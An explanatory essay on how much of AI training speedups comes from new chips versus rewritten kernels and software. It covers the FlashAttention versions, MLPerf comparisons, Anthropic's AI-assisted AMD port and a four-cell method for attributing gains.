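For a text of 4,096 tokens with 128 numbers per token, the scores form a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, which occupies 34 megabytes in a 16-bit format and does not fit on the chip. A standard program writes the scores to main memory, reads them back for the softmax, writes out the weights and reads those back too. These four transfers move 134 megabytes, which takes 67 microseconds at 2 terabytes per second. The two matrix multiplications require 8.6 billion FLOP, which takes 28 microseconds at peak throughput. Moving the data therefore takes more than twice as long as the arithmetic.

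*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) removed most of this traffic by working through the matrix in blocks small enough to stay on the chip. This complicates softmax, which needs a total over each token's whole row of scores. Softmax also subtracts the largest score in the row to keep the exponentials from overflowing, and that score may be in a block the kernel has not reached yet. The kernel therefore keeps a running maximum and a running total, and rescales the total whenever it finds a larger score.

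For example, using powers of 2 for simplicity, a row might have scores of 1 and 3 in one block and 5 and 2 in the next. After the first block, the maximum is 3 and the total is 2⁻² + 2⁰ = 1.25. The second block raises the maximum to 5, so the kernel multiplies the old total by 2⁻², which gives 0.3125, and adds 2⁰ + 2⁻³ = 1.125. The result is 1.4375, the same total a program would get by processing the whole row at once.

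FlashAttention recalculates the attention weights for the backward pass instead of storing them. This adds FLOP but saves time, because recalculating the weights is faster than writing them to memory and reading them back. Dao and colleagues contrast their method with earlier approximate versions of attention, many of which reduced FLOP but did not run faster.

Attention in GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, ran up to 7.6 times as fast as in a standard implementation. The gains for whole training runs were smaller. GPT-2 trained 3 times as fast as with two common software packages, while BERT-large, another older language model, trained only 15% faster than a contest record. BERT-large gained less because the record was a more demanding baseline and because its training texts were half as long, which made attention a smaller share of the work.

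The first version of FlashAttention still used only 25–40% of the A100's peak, compared with 80–90% for well-tuned matrix multiplication. In *FlashAttention-2*, Dao (2023) identified non-matrix arithmetic as one of two main causes. An A100 performs up to 312 teraFLOP/s in its matrix units but only 19.5 elsewhere, so each operation outside the matrix units takes 16 times as long. The new version reduced the number of these operations by postponing some of the rescaling to the end.

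The other cause was how the first version divided the work. It created one job for each attention head (one of several copies of attention that run side by side) in each sequence, so two long sequences with 16 heads each produce only 32 jobs and leave most of the 108 SMs idle. FlashAttention-2 also splits each sequence into parts, and it divides the work within each SM so that less data passes through shared memory, the SM's own fast memory.

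Stanford CRFM's *FlashAttention-2* (2023), a blog post on the same work, describes the new version as a complete rewrite that raised throughput from 124 to 230 teraFLOP/s. In full training of GPT-style models, Dao measured up to 225 teraFLOP/s per chip, an MFU of 72%. This was ordinary systems optimisation rather than re-optimisation, because the chip had not changed. The A100 came out in 2020, so attention took three years to reach 73% of the chip's peak.

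### The same code on the H100

*FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) reports that FlashAttention-2 reached only 35% of peak on the H100. That is about 350 teraFLOP/s, 1.5 times its best speed on the A100, although the H100's peak is 3.2 times the A100's. Well-tuned matrix multiplication reached 80–90% of peak on the H100, so the chip was capable of more.

Part of the problem was that FlashAttention-2 used the A100's matrix instructions instead of the H100's new ones. The larger part was its design, in which each step waits for the one before it. The H100 has a separate unit for copying data between main memory and the SMs, and its matrix units can run while other circuits do other work. A kernel benefits from this only if it starts several operations at once and keeps track of which have finished.

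FlashAttention-3 assigns some groups of threads (the parallel strands of a GPU program) to load data and others to calculate. It makes two calculating groups take turns, so that one does its softmax while the other uses the matrix units. In one test, this alternation alone raised the speed from 570 to 620–640 teraFLOP/s. FlashAttention-3 also overlaps softmax and multiplication within each group. Overall, its forward pass is 1.5 to 2 times as fast as FlashAttention-2's, and its backward pass is 1.5 to 1.75 times as fast.

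FlashAttention-3 reached up to 740 teraFLOP/s on the H100, 3.2 times the A100 record. The chips' peak throughput grew by almost exactly the same factor, but the unchanged code achieved less than half of the gain (on a logarithmic scale). The rest came from the rewrite, which Shah and colleagues published in July 2024, about two years after the H100's launch. Some other kernels with H100-specific code were available earlier, including one in NVIDIA's cuDNN library. FlashAttention-3 outperformed the cuDNN kernel in 16-bit arithmetic on long texts.

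### One tile on the H100 and the B200

The next rewrite is the easiest one to follow in numbers, because Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention-4*, list how much each part of an SM can do per clock cycle. Attention kernels work through the score matrix in tiles. A typical tile covers 128 tokens by 128 tokens, with 128 numbers per token. Its two matrix multiplications require 4 × 128³, or 8.4 million FLOP, and its softmax requires 128², or 16,384 exponentials. Dividing by the rates gives the time on one SM:

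| | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix FLOP per cycle (BF16) | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Exponentials per cycle | 16 | 16 |
| Cycles for the matrix multiplications | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| Cycles for the exponentials | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Total, one after the other | 3,072 | 2,048 |
| Total, perfectly overlapped | 2,048 | 1,024 |

On the H100, the multiplications for a tile take 2,048 cycles and the exponentials take 1,024, so a kernel that overlaps the two can hide the exponentials completely with 1,024 cycles to spare. On the B200, both take 1,024 cycles, so any delay in the exponentials holds up the whole tile.

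A kernel that doesn't overlap matrix multiplications with exponentials would gain only 1.5-fold from matrix units that are twice as fast, with its time per tile falling from 3,072 to 2,048 cycles. The matrix units would be busy 50% of the time, down from 67%. The B200 also has 148 SMs instead of 132 and a slightly faster clock, which together raise the throughput of every unit by 13%. For the whole chip, peak matrix throughput therefore rose 2.27-fold and exponential throughput 1.13-fold, and the kernel without overlap would gain 1.7-fold.

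The same imbalance already appears on the H100 when a kernel switches from 16-bit numbers to FP8. The multiplications take half as long, but the exponentials take the same time. FlashAttention-3 reached almost 1,200 teraFLOP/s in FP8, about 60% of that format's peak, compared with 75% in 16-bit.

In the backward pass, the bottleneck is shared memory, which delivers 128 bytes per cycle on both chips. For the same tile on the B200, the five matrix multiplications take 2,560 cycles, the exponentials 1,024, and the shared memory traffic 3,328. Even if all three overlapped perfectly, the matrix units would be busy only 77% of the time. At the H100's rate, the same multiplications would take 5,120 cycles, which leaves much more time to move data.

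Zadouri and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates are simplified and leave out other limits, such as ordinary arithmetic and the bandwidth of registers, the small stores that hold each thread's current values. The paper's figures are also slightly inconsistent, though both versions put the bottleneck outside the matrix units. In the introduction, exponentials and shared-memory traffic exceed the matrix work by 25–60%, but in the worked figures they tie with it in the forward pass and exceed it by 30% in the backward pass.

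### How FlashAttention-4 dealt with the new bottlenecks

A chip can calculate exponentials without its exponential unit. The kernel expresses each one as a power of 2 and splits the exponent into a whole number and a fraction. The whole-number part is almost free, because floating-point numbers already store a power of 2 and the kernel only has to add to it. For a fraction *f*, a short polynomial is accurate enough:

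2^f ≈ 1 + 0.6951*f* + 0.2276*f*² + 0.0771*f*³

To calculate 2^−2.5, for example, the kernel splits −2.5 into −3 and 0.5. The polynomial gives 1.4141 for 2^0.5 (the true value is 1.4142), and dividing by 2³ gives 0.1768. The polynomial's largest error is about 600 times the exponential unit's, but this hardly matters because the kernel then rounds the result to BF16, which introduces an error over 40 times larger than the polynomial's.

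The polynomial runs on the SM's general arithmetic units, in parallel with the exponential unit. FlashAttention-4 uses it for only 10–25% of the exponentials because it takes up registers that the kernel needs elsewhere. At 25%, the exponential unit's time per tile falls from 1,024 to 768 cycles, which restores some of the slack.

The kernel also skips most of the rescaling. It rescales only if a new running maximum would change the earlier results by a factor of more than 256. In the earlier example, the maximum rose from 3 to 5, a factor of only 4, so FlashAttention-4 would keep 3 as the reference and add 2² + 2⁻¹ to the old total of 1.25, giving 5.75. This is 4 times the earlier answer of 1.4375, and the factor cancels in the final division.

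Other changes depend on circuits that the H100 doesn't have. On the H100, the results of a matrix multiplication go into registers, which are scarce. Each SM of the B200 has 256 kilobytes of tensor memory, a separate store for these results. This leaves room for larger tiles and lets several multiplications be in progress while other circuits compute softmax. Two of the B200's SMs can also share one multiplication, each loading half of one input. In the backward pass, this sharing cuts the shared-memory time from 3,328 to 2,688 cycles, only 5% more than the multiplications take.

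With all of this, FlashAttention-4 reached 1,613 teraFLOP/s, or 71% of peak. In the forward pass, it was 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast as cuDNN 9.13 and 2.1 to 2.7 times as fast as a kernel written in Triton, a language that makes programming easier by leaving many of the hardware details to a compiler. The Triton kernel was slower even though it used B200-specific instructions.

The advantage over cuDNN did not last. The team's blog post, also called *FlashAttention-4*, reports that newer versions of cuDNN include many of the same techniques and are about as fast. The two teams had worked together, and NVIDIA employees helped write both the FlashAttention-3 and FlashAttention-4 papers. The speeds are the teams' own best results, but the code is public, so anyone with the chip can check them.

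The comparison excluded FlashAttention-3, the fastest attention code for the previous chip generation, because it does not run on a B200. It uses matrix instructions that NVIDIA dropped from the newer chip. An analyst therefore can't measure the B200's contribution by running FlashAttention-3 on both chips.

Some of the new code also helps older chips. FlashAttention-4 starts the longest jobs first, so that no SM is still busy with a long job after the others have finished. On an H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, this scheduling made attention 4–8% faster in its standard form and 7–14% faster in a variant that shares data between heads. An analyst who counted the whole rewrite as re-optimisation for the B200 would include gains that don't depend on the new chip.

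The other remedies may not be needed for long. Zadouri and colleagues note that the B300 calculates 32 exponentials per cycle, twice as many as the B200. If its BF16 matrix rate is the same as the B200's, the example tile takes 512 cycles for the exponentials and 1,024 for the multiplications, the same ratio as on the H100. BF16 code would then have little need for the polynomial, though shorter number formats could bring the problem back.

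### From one kernel to a whole cluster

Like FP4 arithmetic, a faster attention kernel speeds up only part of a training run. Suppose attention accounts for 10% of a model's FLOP and runs at 35% of peak, while everything else runs at 85%. Attention then takes 21% of the time. Raising attention to 75% of peak, as FlashAttention-3 did, makes the whole run about 13% faster. The gain would be larger for models trained on long texts.

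Chips also spend time exchanging data, and the balance between computation and communication shifts between generations too. A large model does not fit on one chip, so engineers either split each layer across several chips or place successive layers on successive groups of chips, like an assembly line. Splitting each layer requires fast links because the chips exchange results at every layer. The assembly line requires much less communication, but the groups have to wait for one another. The forward pass runs down the line and the backward pass runs back up it, so the last group is idle at the start and end of each training step, and the first group is idle for part of the middle.

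With *p* groups in the line and *m* small batches passing through it, the chips are idle for a fraction (*p* − 1) / (*m* + *p* − 1) of the time. Suppose a model needs 128 chips. In the usual H100 servers, eight chips share fast links, so engineers might split each layer eight ways and use a line of 16 groups. With 64 small batches per step, the chips are idle 19% of the time. A GB200 rack connects 72 chips with fast links. If engineers split each layer 64 ways, the line has two groups, and the idle time falls to 1.5%.

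In practice, a 64-way split leaves each chip with small pieces of each matrix, which it multiplies less efficiently, so the best division probably lies in between. Engineers have to find it by testing. The old division would run unchanged on the new rack, but it would keep its 19% idle time and make little use of the larger group.

Slower links can also affect the model's design. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on H800 chips, which NVIDIA made for the Chinese market under US export rules and which have slower links than the H100. In most of its layers, the model uses eight of 256 sub-networks, called experts, for each token. The experts are on different machines, so tokens have to be sent between machines. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes limiting each token to at most four machines and setting aside 20 of each chip's 132 SMs, or 15%, to manage the communication so that the others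 would spend less time waiting.

The technology analyst Ben Thompson argued in January 2025 that these choices make sense only for a company restricted to the H800 (quoted in Willison, 2026). He thought that with H100s, DeepSeek would probably have used a larger cluster and far fewer optimisations. Thompson was inferring this from outside the company, and his claim is probably too strong, since sending less data between machines saves time on an H100 too. But the four-machine rule is part of the model's architecture, and analysts normally count better architectures as algorithmic progress. Here the architecture was partly a response to a particular chip, so even F, the FLOP needed to reach a given ability, can depend on the hardware.

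### What re-optimisation costs

The work is slow partly because the details of a new chip are hard to find out. In another passage that Willison quotes, a Stanford team that wrote H100 kernels in 2024 complained that one of the chip's memory layouts was "flat-out incorrectly documented" and took considerable time to figure out.

The version of FlashAttention for the H100 appeared about two years after the chip. The team released its first code for the B200 around the middle of 2025 (eight months before the March 2026 write-up), more than a year after NVIDIA announced the Blackwell generation. The shorter delay may reflect experience, better tools, or both. FlashAttention-4 is written in a Python-based language, and its forward kernel compiles in 2.5 seconds, compared with 55 for FlashAttention-3, so engineers can try out ideas much faster.

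A developer can use a new chip before code has been rewritten for it, but doing so may not save money. FlashAttention-2 ran about 1.5 times as fast on the H100 as on the A100. If an H100 cost more than 1.5 times as much to rent, the attention part of a training run cost more on the H100 until a better kernel arrived. Postponing a large run until the software is ready can therefore be cheaper, though a developer racing competitors may not want to wait.

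Re-optimisation is also a fixed cost, so it matters much less to large developers. A company that rents 10,000 H100s at $2.35 an hour, the contract price SemiAnalysis reported for March 2026, pays about $206 million a year. Kernels that make its runs 10% faster would save it about $19 million a year, enough to pay for a large engineering team. A research group with 100 chips would save about $190,000, which might not pay for one specialist. Small users depend on free code such as FlashAttention and cuDNN, so they get much of a new chip's speed only when someone else publishes kernels for it.

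Developers that use several families of chips have to do this rewriting for each family. Anthropic trains and serves its Claude models on NVIDIA and AMD chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. In a video for investors that Willison transcribed, Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, says that each chip needs tailored software, which is "expensive and difficult to build". Software written for one kind of chip can also have bugs that don't affect the others. Willison points to an earlier Anthropic report on technical failures, which described bugs that affected only its TPU systems.

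Moving code between chip families is harder than moving it between generations of one family. Most AI software uses CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform. AMD's counterpart is ROCm, and AMD offers a tool that converts CUDA code automatically. But a converted kernel would still have tile sizes and overlaps chosen for an NVIDIA chip, so it could give correct results but run slowly.

### Anthropic's three-day port to AMD

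In the same video, from November 2026, Brown says that adopting a new chip platform once took dozens of engineers months of work. When Anthropic started using AMD chips this year, it gave the job to its model Claude Mythos Preview. According to Brown, the model got Claude running on AMD "in just three days, with basically no human intervention" and ported or wrote almost all of the kernels.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs* compares this statement with the fine print. A footnote in the video says the three days covered only prompt processing for one Anthropic model on AMD's MI355X chip, "at a useful level of performance". Prompt processing is the stage in which a model reads its input before replying. The footnote gives 6 to 12 months for the traditional method, an estimate based on Anthropic's past experience with new chips. Taken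 at face value, that is a 60- to 120-fold reduction. But the older projects may have covered much more than prompt processing, such as generating replies and making the system reliable enough for customers. Anthropic's prospectus for its share sale says only that its engineers, with Claude's help, now bring new chips into use faster, without giving a number of days.

The three-day port covered only prompt processing, so it is weak evidence of how long it would take to move a training run. Prompt processing resembles the forward pass. Training also needs a backward pass, which had a different bottleneck on the B200 and needed different remedies, and it needs thousands of chips to exchange data at every step.

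Code can also run on a chip without running efficiently. FlashAttention-2 ran on the H100 from the start, but at less than half the speed that later code reached. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic hasn't said how fast its model runs on AMD chips compared with NVIDIA's. A "useful level" could mean 20% of peak or 70%, and each FLOP would cost 3.5 times as much at 20% as at 70%.

Anthropic also had a strong interest in the story because it was about to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls computing power deepest business dilemma* (Ghaffary and Forgash, 2026) put the offering at up to $64.4 billion, plus a private placement of $26 billion. The claim is the company's own account, and it advertises both the product and the strategy of using many kinds of chips. AMD has an interest too. The Decoder's *Anthropic will deploy 2 gigawatts of AMD GPUs for Claude* reports that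 AMD is investing up to $5 billion in Anthropic and will use Claude to improve ROCm.

Other statements from 2026 suggest the same thing, though they come from people with similar interests. Tom's Hardware reports that Philippe Tillet of OpenAI, another AMD customer, said at an AMD event in July that a single engineer had confirmed within a few days that everything worked on AMD's newest systems. He also said that AI agents were taking over the work of kernel engineers. An AMD executive said that some AI-written kernels were better than the best hand-tuned ones. Jensen Huang, then NVIDIA's chief executive, had said in April that his company also uses a lot of AI to write kernels, but that nobody knows its chips better than its own staff.

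In August 2025, AMD researchers ran the only controlled comparison that Tom's Hardware lists, testing an AI agent against 30 kernels written by experts. The agent got 19 of them right, and its kernels averaged 0.92 times the experts' speed. An agent that fails on 11 of 30 kernels could not have ported a model without human help. AI systems have improved so much since then that the result is weak evidence of what they can do now. But the test measured both correctness and speed against expert code, and Anthropic has published neither for its AMD port.

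If AI systems can do this work in days, the gains from a new chip and from its new software will arrive almost together. Comparing dates will then be less useful for separating them, and more of the combined gain will look like hardware progress. However, according to a July 2026 SemiAnalysis article cited by Tom's Hardware, every AI agent that writes kernels needs chips to test them on, and AMD's own developers have had too few. Anthropic expects its first chips from AMD's next generation, the MI450, in the first half of 2027, and intends to use them for both training and serving Claude.

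## Comparing old and new code on old and new chips

To separate the gains from a chip and its code, an analyst has to change one and hold the other fixed. Developers rarely publish such tests of their own training runs. The closest public substitute is MLPerf Training, a contest that the industry consortium MLCommons holds about every six months. Chip makers, server makers and cloud companies train the same models to the same quality targets, and the score is the training time.

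### What the contest holds fixed

Most comparisons in this section come from the contest's Closed division, in which everyone trains the same reference model with largely prescribed settings. According to CoreWeave, entrants in the division's "Available" category can use only hardware that customers can already buy or rent. They choose the type and number of chips, the kernels, the number format and how to divide the model among chips.

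The rules keep the FLOP needed to reach the target (F in the cost formula) roughly constant, so the number of chips multiplied by the time shows how much speed each chip delivers (U × P). A number format that harms accuracy speeds up training by less than its raw speed suggests, because the run must continue until the model reaches the target. In its first FP4 entries, NVIDIA switched back to FP8 for the last few training steps to recover accuracy.

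The contest also has an Open division, and one entry there shows why the Closed division's stricter rules matter. In MLCommons' collection of statements on round 6.0 (June 2026), the server maker HPE describes training Llama 3.1 405B, a 405-billion-parameter language model from Meta, on a single rack of GB300 chips. Training time fell from 475 minutes to 158 when HPE shortened the warm-up at the start of training, and to 50 when it also used smaller batches. HPE credits the whole 9.5-fold gain to these settings. Anyone who compared the 50-minute result with a Closed entry could wrongly attribute the gain to a much better chip.

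MLPerf measures speed well, but its tests are so short that they can miss damage that builds up slowly, such as the late divergence in Agrusa and colleagues' 4-bit tests. In one MLPerf test, 512 GB200 chips took 121 minutes to reach the target. NVIDIA reports up to 1,960 teraFLOP/s per chip on the same model. At that speed, the chips would have processed about 3 billion tokens, or 0.02% of the 15 trillion in the model's full training.

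### Why vendors' entries are informative but selective

Entrants have to publish their code, and other participants review the results. Some results can also be checked against one another. AMD says ten partners entered its chips in round 6.0, and that their times on two language models came within 6% of its own. Results can also reflect badly on the companies that submit them. IEEE Spectrum's *Nvidia’s Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark* concluded from the results of round 5.0 (June 2025) that AMD was one generation behind, because its newest chip only matched NVIDIA's H200.

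However, companies choose which tests to enter. *Technical Dive into AMD's MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission* (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2026) lists three tests for AMD, while NVIDIA entered every test in the round. Google entered only DeepSeek-V3, saying that it best represented what its customers train. In round 6.1 (November 2026), Google added a test of reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the results of its own attempts at a task. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* found only one test that allowed a clean three-way comparison of chips. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* similarly objects that companies in MLPerf's inference contest each highlight the configurations that suit them.

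A company may leave out an entry because the result was poor or because it needed its engineers for other work, so the published gains probably lean towards tests where somebody worked hard and succeeded. Some of that work is also useless elsewhere. For an image classifier in round 2.0, NVIDIA chose 527 machines and batches of 67,456 images because that batch size divides the training set almost evenly. Avoiding a mostly wasted final batch made the run 3.5% faster.

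A chip's name does not fully describe the hardware either. The benchmarking company KRAI found that one fine-tuning test took 30–35% longer on GH200s than on the same number of H200s, although both belong to the Hopper generation. KRAI attributes most of the difference to the GH200s drawing less power, about 510 watts each compared with about 700 for the H200s.

### Newer code on the same chips

The simplest way to measure systems optimisation is to compare entries that used the same chips in different rounds. The table gives the gain in speed per chip:

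| Chip | Period | Test | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Rounds 0.7 to 2.0 (2020–2022) | BERT (language) | 2.69× |
| A100 | Same | DLRM (recommendations) | 2.08× |
| A100 | Same | Mask R-CNN (object detection) | 2.01× |
| A100 | Same | ResNet-50 (image classification) | 1.46× |
| A100 | Same | MiniGo (the game of Go) | 1.17× |
| H100 | Rounds 2.1 to 3.0 (six months) | Four older tests | 1.06–1.17× |
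| GB200 | Rounds 5.0 to 5.1 (June to November 2025) | Llama 3.1 405B | up to 1.4× |
| GB300 | Rounds 5.1 to 6.0 (November 2025 to June 2026) | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.23× |
| Several NVIDIA chips | Round 6.1 (November 2026) | Varies | 1.2–1.85× |
| Several AMD chips | Round 6.1 | Varies | about 1.2× |

NVIDIA describes the A100's per-chip gain as "up to 2.1x", but its own results include 2.69× for BERT. The geometric mean of the five tests is 1.8×, so code alone made the A100 about a third faster each year. The spread matters as much as the mean, because a forecaster would estimate a gain of 64% a year from BERT alone but only 8% from MiniGo alone.

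The largest A100 gain in the same post, 5.7×, is a poor measure of software progress because it compares the fastest entry in each round, regardless of how many chips each used. The record for Llama 3.1 405B has the same problem. In round 5.1, NVIDIA trained the model 2.7 times as fast as in its best Blackwell entry of the previous round, but it used 5,120 chips instead of 2,496, so speed per chip rose only about 1.3-fold. In an entry that used 2,560 chips, nearly the same number as the earlier one, speed per chip rose 1.42-fold.

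For the H100, NVIDIA reports gains of 17% on BERT, 8.4% on ResNet-50, 8.2% on a medical imaging model and 6.1% on Mask R-CNN. Part of the BERT gain came from speeding up random number generation, which is needed because training BERT involves switching off random parts of the model. This step became a bottleneck on the H100 because the chip's matrix units had improved faster than its ability to generate random numbers. Using 8-bit instead of 32-bit random numbers made the whole run 4% faster.

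The GB300 row of the table comes from the cloud company Lambda, whose 72-chip system needed 14.25 minutes in round 5.1 and 11.59 in round 6.0. NVIDIA's own tests give larger gains on a larger model. On DeepSeek-V3, NVIDIA raised the GB300's speed from 1,298 to 1,648 teraFLOP/s per chip in three months. Its post lists these changes among the optimisations for round 6.0:

| Change | Gain on DeepSeek-V3 |
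|---|---|
| Running each training step without waiting for the CPU, and merging small operations into larger kernels | more than 8% |
| Faster routing of tokens to experts | 5% |
| Better overlap of communication and calculation | 8% |
| More even division of work between groups of chips | 4% |
| 8-bit arithmetic in attention | not given |

The four listed gains multiply to 1.27, exactly the measured improvement. This is partly luck, since the attention change must have contributed something and NVIDIA did not necessarily measure every item from the same starting point. Systems optimisation usually consists of several modest improvements like these in different parts of the software. The first item also sped up a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, by 93%, so the value of a code change can depend heavily on the model.

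That first change is purely software, but its full benefit depends on the chip because it uses more memory. NVIDIA notes that the GB300 has enough to spare. A chip with less memory might have to recompute activations or split the model into smaller pieces, which would cancel some of the gain.

The most recent gains are large for such a short period. Hardwareluxx reports that AMD's results in round 6.1 improved by about 20% on unchanged hardware and NVIDIA's by 20–85%, depending on the model. It also mentions AI coding agents that monitor training and adapt the kernels, which is consistent with accounts from AMD, OpenAI and Anthropic of AI-written kernels. However, the round includes no comparison of work done with and without agents.

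The measured software gain also depends on which software an analyst tracks. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Blackwell GB300 Sets New AI Training Records* relays NVIDIA's results for three software packages that can train DeepSeek-V3 on the same chip. By June 2026, NVIDIA's own Megatron Core reached 1,648 teraFLOP/s, TorchTitan 1,197 and JAX 1,025. Megatron Core had improved 1.5-fold since November 2025, and JAX almost tenfold since January. A team that used JAX throughout would have seen a large software gain, but most of it would have been one-time catching up, and JAX was still the slowest of the three.

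### A year of H100 software

SemiAnalysis tested successive versions of NVIDIA's software more systematically. Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, report the speed of training GPT-3, with its original 175 billion parameters, on 128 H100s. The model, batch size and text length stayed the same, so only the code changed. Since the H100's FP8 peak is twice its BF16 peak, a given MFU represents twice as much delivered speed in FP8:

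| Software version | BF16 MFU | FP8 MFU | BF16 speed (teraFLOP/s) | FP8 speed (teraFLOP/s) | FP8's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 34% | 29.5% | 336 | 584 | 1.74× |
| December 2024 | 54% | 39.5% | 534 | 782 | 1.46× |
| Gain from new code | 1.59× | 1.34× | 1.59× | 1.34× | |

Patel and Nishball attribute the gains partly to better matrix kernels and to communication code that occupies fewer of the chip's processors. At $1.42 per chip-hour, excluding any rental margin, the cost of training GPT-3 in FP8 on its original 300 billion tokens fell from $218,000 to $162,000.

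The advantage of FP8 shrank from about 1.7× to 1.5× because the BF16 code improved faster, while the chip and the format stayed the same. An analyst who measured this advantage in January and treated it as a fixed property of the H100 would have overestimated it in December. The advantage also varies with the model. On about 2,000 H100s, the same article's utilisation figures imply an advantage of 1.6× for Llama 3 405B but only 1.3× for Llama 3 70B.

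Progress then seems to have slowed. On Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model than GPT-3, speed increased only slightly between November 2024 and April 2025, almost two years after Hopper chips went into mass use. Perhaps the easy gains were gone. But Llama 3 8B was also easier to run well from the start, because it doesn't have to be split across many chips, which leaves less room to improve communication between them. Without a GPT-3 result for April 2025, it's hard to tell which explanation is right.

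Patel and Nishball used NVIDIA's test scripts on NVIDIA's own cluster, so their figures show what good code could achieve rather than what customers typically got. Meta reached an MFU of 41% in BF16 when it trained Llama 3 405B on 16,000 H100s, compared with 54% in the later tests on up to 2,304 chips. The gap comes partly from the newer code and partly from the difference in scale.

### How Blackwell's lead over Hopper grew

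A claim that a new chip is "three times as fast" as the old one depends on the date of the code for each chip. Llama 3.1 405B is the best case for checking this, because NVIDIA entered it at the same scale of 512 chips with several generations. The times marked "about" follow from the ratios that NVIDIA published:

| Newer entry | Older entry | Minutes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200, round 5.0 | Hopper, round 5.0 | 121 against 269 | 2.2× |
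| GB200, round 5.1 | Hopper, round 5.0 | about 84 against 269 | 3.2× |
| GB300, round 5.1 | Hopper, round 5.0 | about 64 against 269 | 4.2× |
| GB300, round 5.1 | GB200, round 5.0 | about 64 against 121 | 1.9× |
| GB300, round 5.1 | GB200, round 5.1 | about 64 against about 84 | 1.3× |

The GB200's lead over Hopper grew from 2.2× to 3.2× in five months. NVIDIA's footnotes to the 3.2× claim list the same Hopper result it had used for the 2.2× claim, entry 5.0-0014, which ran older FP8 code. The entire increase therefore came from newer code for the GB200, including the change from FP8 to FP4.

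The comparison within the Blackwell generation has the same flaw. NVIDIA says the GB300 was 1.9 times as fast as the GB200 was "last round". It was only 1.3 times as fast as the GB200 in the same round, slightly less than the 1.5× ratio between their FP4 peaks. Digital Citizen's article reports a larger gap on DeepSeek-V3, with 1,648 teraFLOP/s for the GB300 and 606 for the GB200, a ratio of 2.7. In round 6.0, NVIDIA put the GB300's lead at no more than 1.6× at equal scale, so the 606 figure most likely came from much older software.

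Many other published ratios also compare results from different dates. NVIDIA claimed that the H100 was up to 3.1 times as fast as the A100, but it compared the H100 running round 3.0 code with the A100 running round 2.1 code. In round 5.0, NVIDIA used new Hopper results only for Llama 3.1 405B; the other Hopper times in its comparison came from the previous round. MLCommons reported that in round 5.0 a fine-tuning test ran 2.10 times as fast as six months earlier and an image generator 2.28 times as fast, but these gains combine new chips with new code. Older tests improved less, which suggests that engineers put more work into the newer ones.

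The choice of date also affects how much training the GB200 appears to deliver per dollar. Patel and Nishball estimate that it costs 1.6 times as much per chip as an H100 to own and run. A 2.2-fold lead in speed therefore gives about 1.4 times as much training per dollar, and a 3.2-fold lead gives twice as much. NVIDIA also gets almost 2×, using rental prices. These figures assume that the chips keep running. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball reported that nobody had yet completed a large training run on the GB200, partly because the copper connections in its racks were unreliable.

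NVIDIA's next generation, Vera Rubin, first appeared in round 6.1. NVIDIA (2026) claims up to twice the performance of Blackwell Ultra, the generation that includes the GB300. IT之家's *谷歌第七代自研 Ironwood TPU 交卷*, a Chinese news report relaying NVIDIA's figures, gives times on DeepSeek-V3 with 1,024 chips of 4.14 minutes for Rubin and 8.03 minutes for the GB300, a ratio of 1.94. CoreWeave entered both Rubin and GB200 systems in the same round and found that Rubin had a 2.7-fold lead on DeepSeek-V3 but only a 1.9-fold lead on Llama 3.1 8B.

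These comparisons at least use code from the same date, but Blackwell's code was more mature because engineers had worked on it for much longer. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, promises that Rubin's performance will keep improving with new software. If it improves faster than Blackwell's, later ratios will be higher than today's, as happened after the GB200's initial 2.2×.

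### The four cells

A complete comparison needs four measurements: the old chip and the new chip, each with the old code and the new code. Take these invented speeds:

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old chip | 100 | 110 |
| New chip | 150 | 300 |

Together, the new chip and new code are three times as fast. How much of that came from the chip depends on which change the analyst makes first:

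| Order | Factor for hardware | Factor for software | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip first, then code | 150 / 100 = 1.5 | 300 / 150 = 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Code first, then chip | 300 / 110 = 2.7 | 110 / 100 = 1.1 | 3.0 |

Neither order is wrong. A team that keeps its old code and buys the new chip gains 1.5×. A team that has already installed the new code on its old chip gains 2.7× when it upgrades. The disagreement comes from the interaction term:

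**interaction = (300 × 100) / (150 × 110) = 1.82**

If the chip and the code contributed independently, the new code would make the new chip 10% faster, as it did the old one, and the combined speed would be 165. The actual speed is 1.82 times that, so the total gain is 1.5 (new chip alone) × 1.1 (new code alone) × 1.82 (interaction between them). On a logarithmic scale, the interaction accounts for 54% of the gain, more than the new chip alone and the new code alone combined.

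Some purposes require a division into only two parts. The usual neutral choice is the Shapley split, named after Lloyd Shapley, who devised it in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants. It averages each cause's contribution over every possible order. Because the gains here multiply, the analyst averages their logarithms, which is the same as taking the geometric mean:

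**hardware = √(1.5 × 2.73) = 2.02**

**software = √(2.0 × 1.1) = 1.48**

The two results multiply to 3.0, so nothing is missing or counted twice. On a logarithmic scale, hardware and software in effect each get their own factor plus half of the interaction. For hardware, this gives 1.5 × √1.82 = 2.02, which is 64% of the total gain on that scale.

The drawback is that no team gains 2.02× by changing only its chips. Dividing the interaction equally is a convention about fairness, and an analyst could reasonably reject it if, say, the new code took a year of work and the chip needed no changes. The split also depends on the scale. Averaging differences in speed instead of logarithms gives hardware 120 of the 200 extra units, or 60%. Publishing all four measurements avoids these problems because readers can calculate whichever split they need.

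The table grows with each additional cause. If the training method changes as well as the chip and the kernels, there are eight cells to measure and six possible orders in which to apply the changes. Few teams would pay for all eight runs at full scale.

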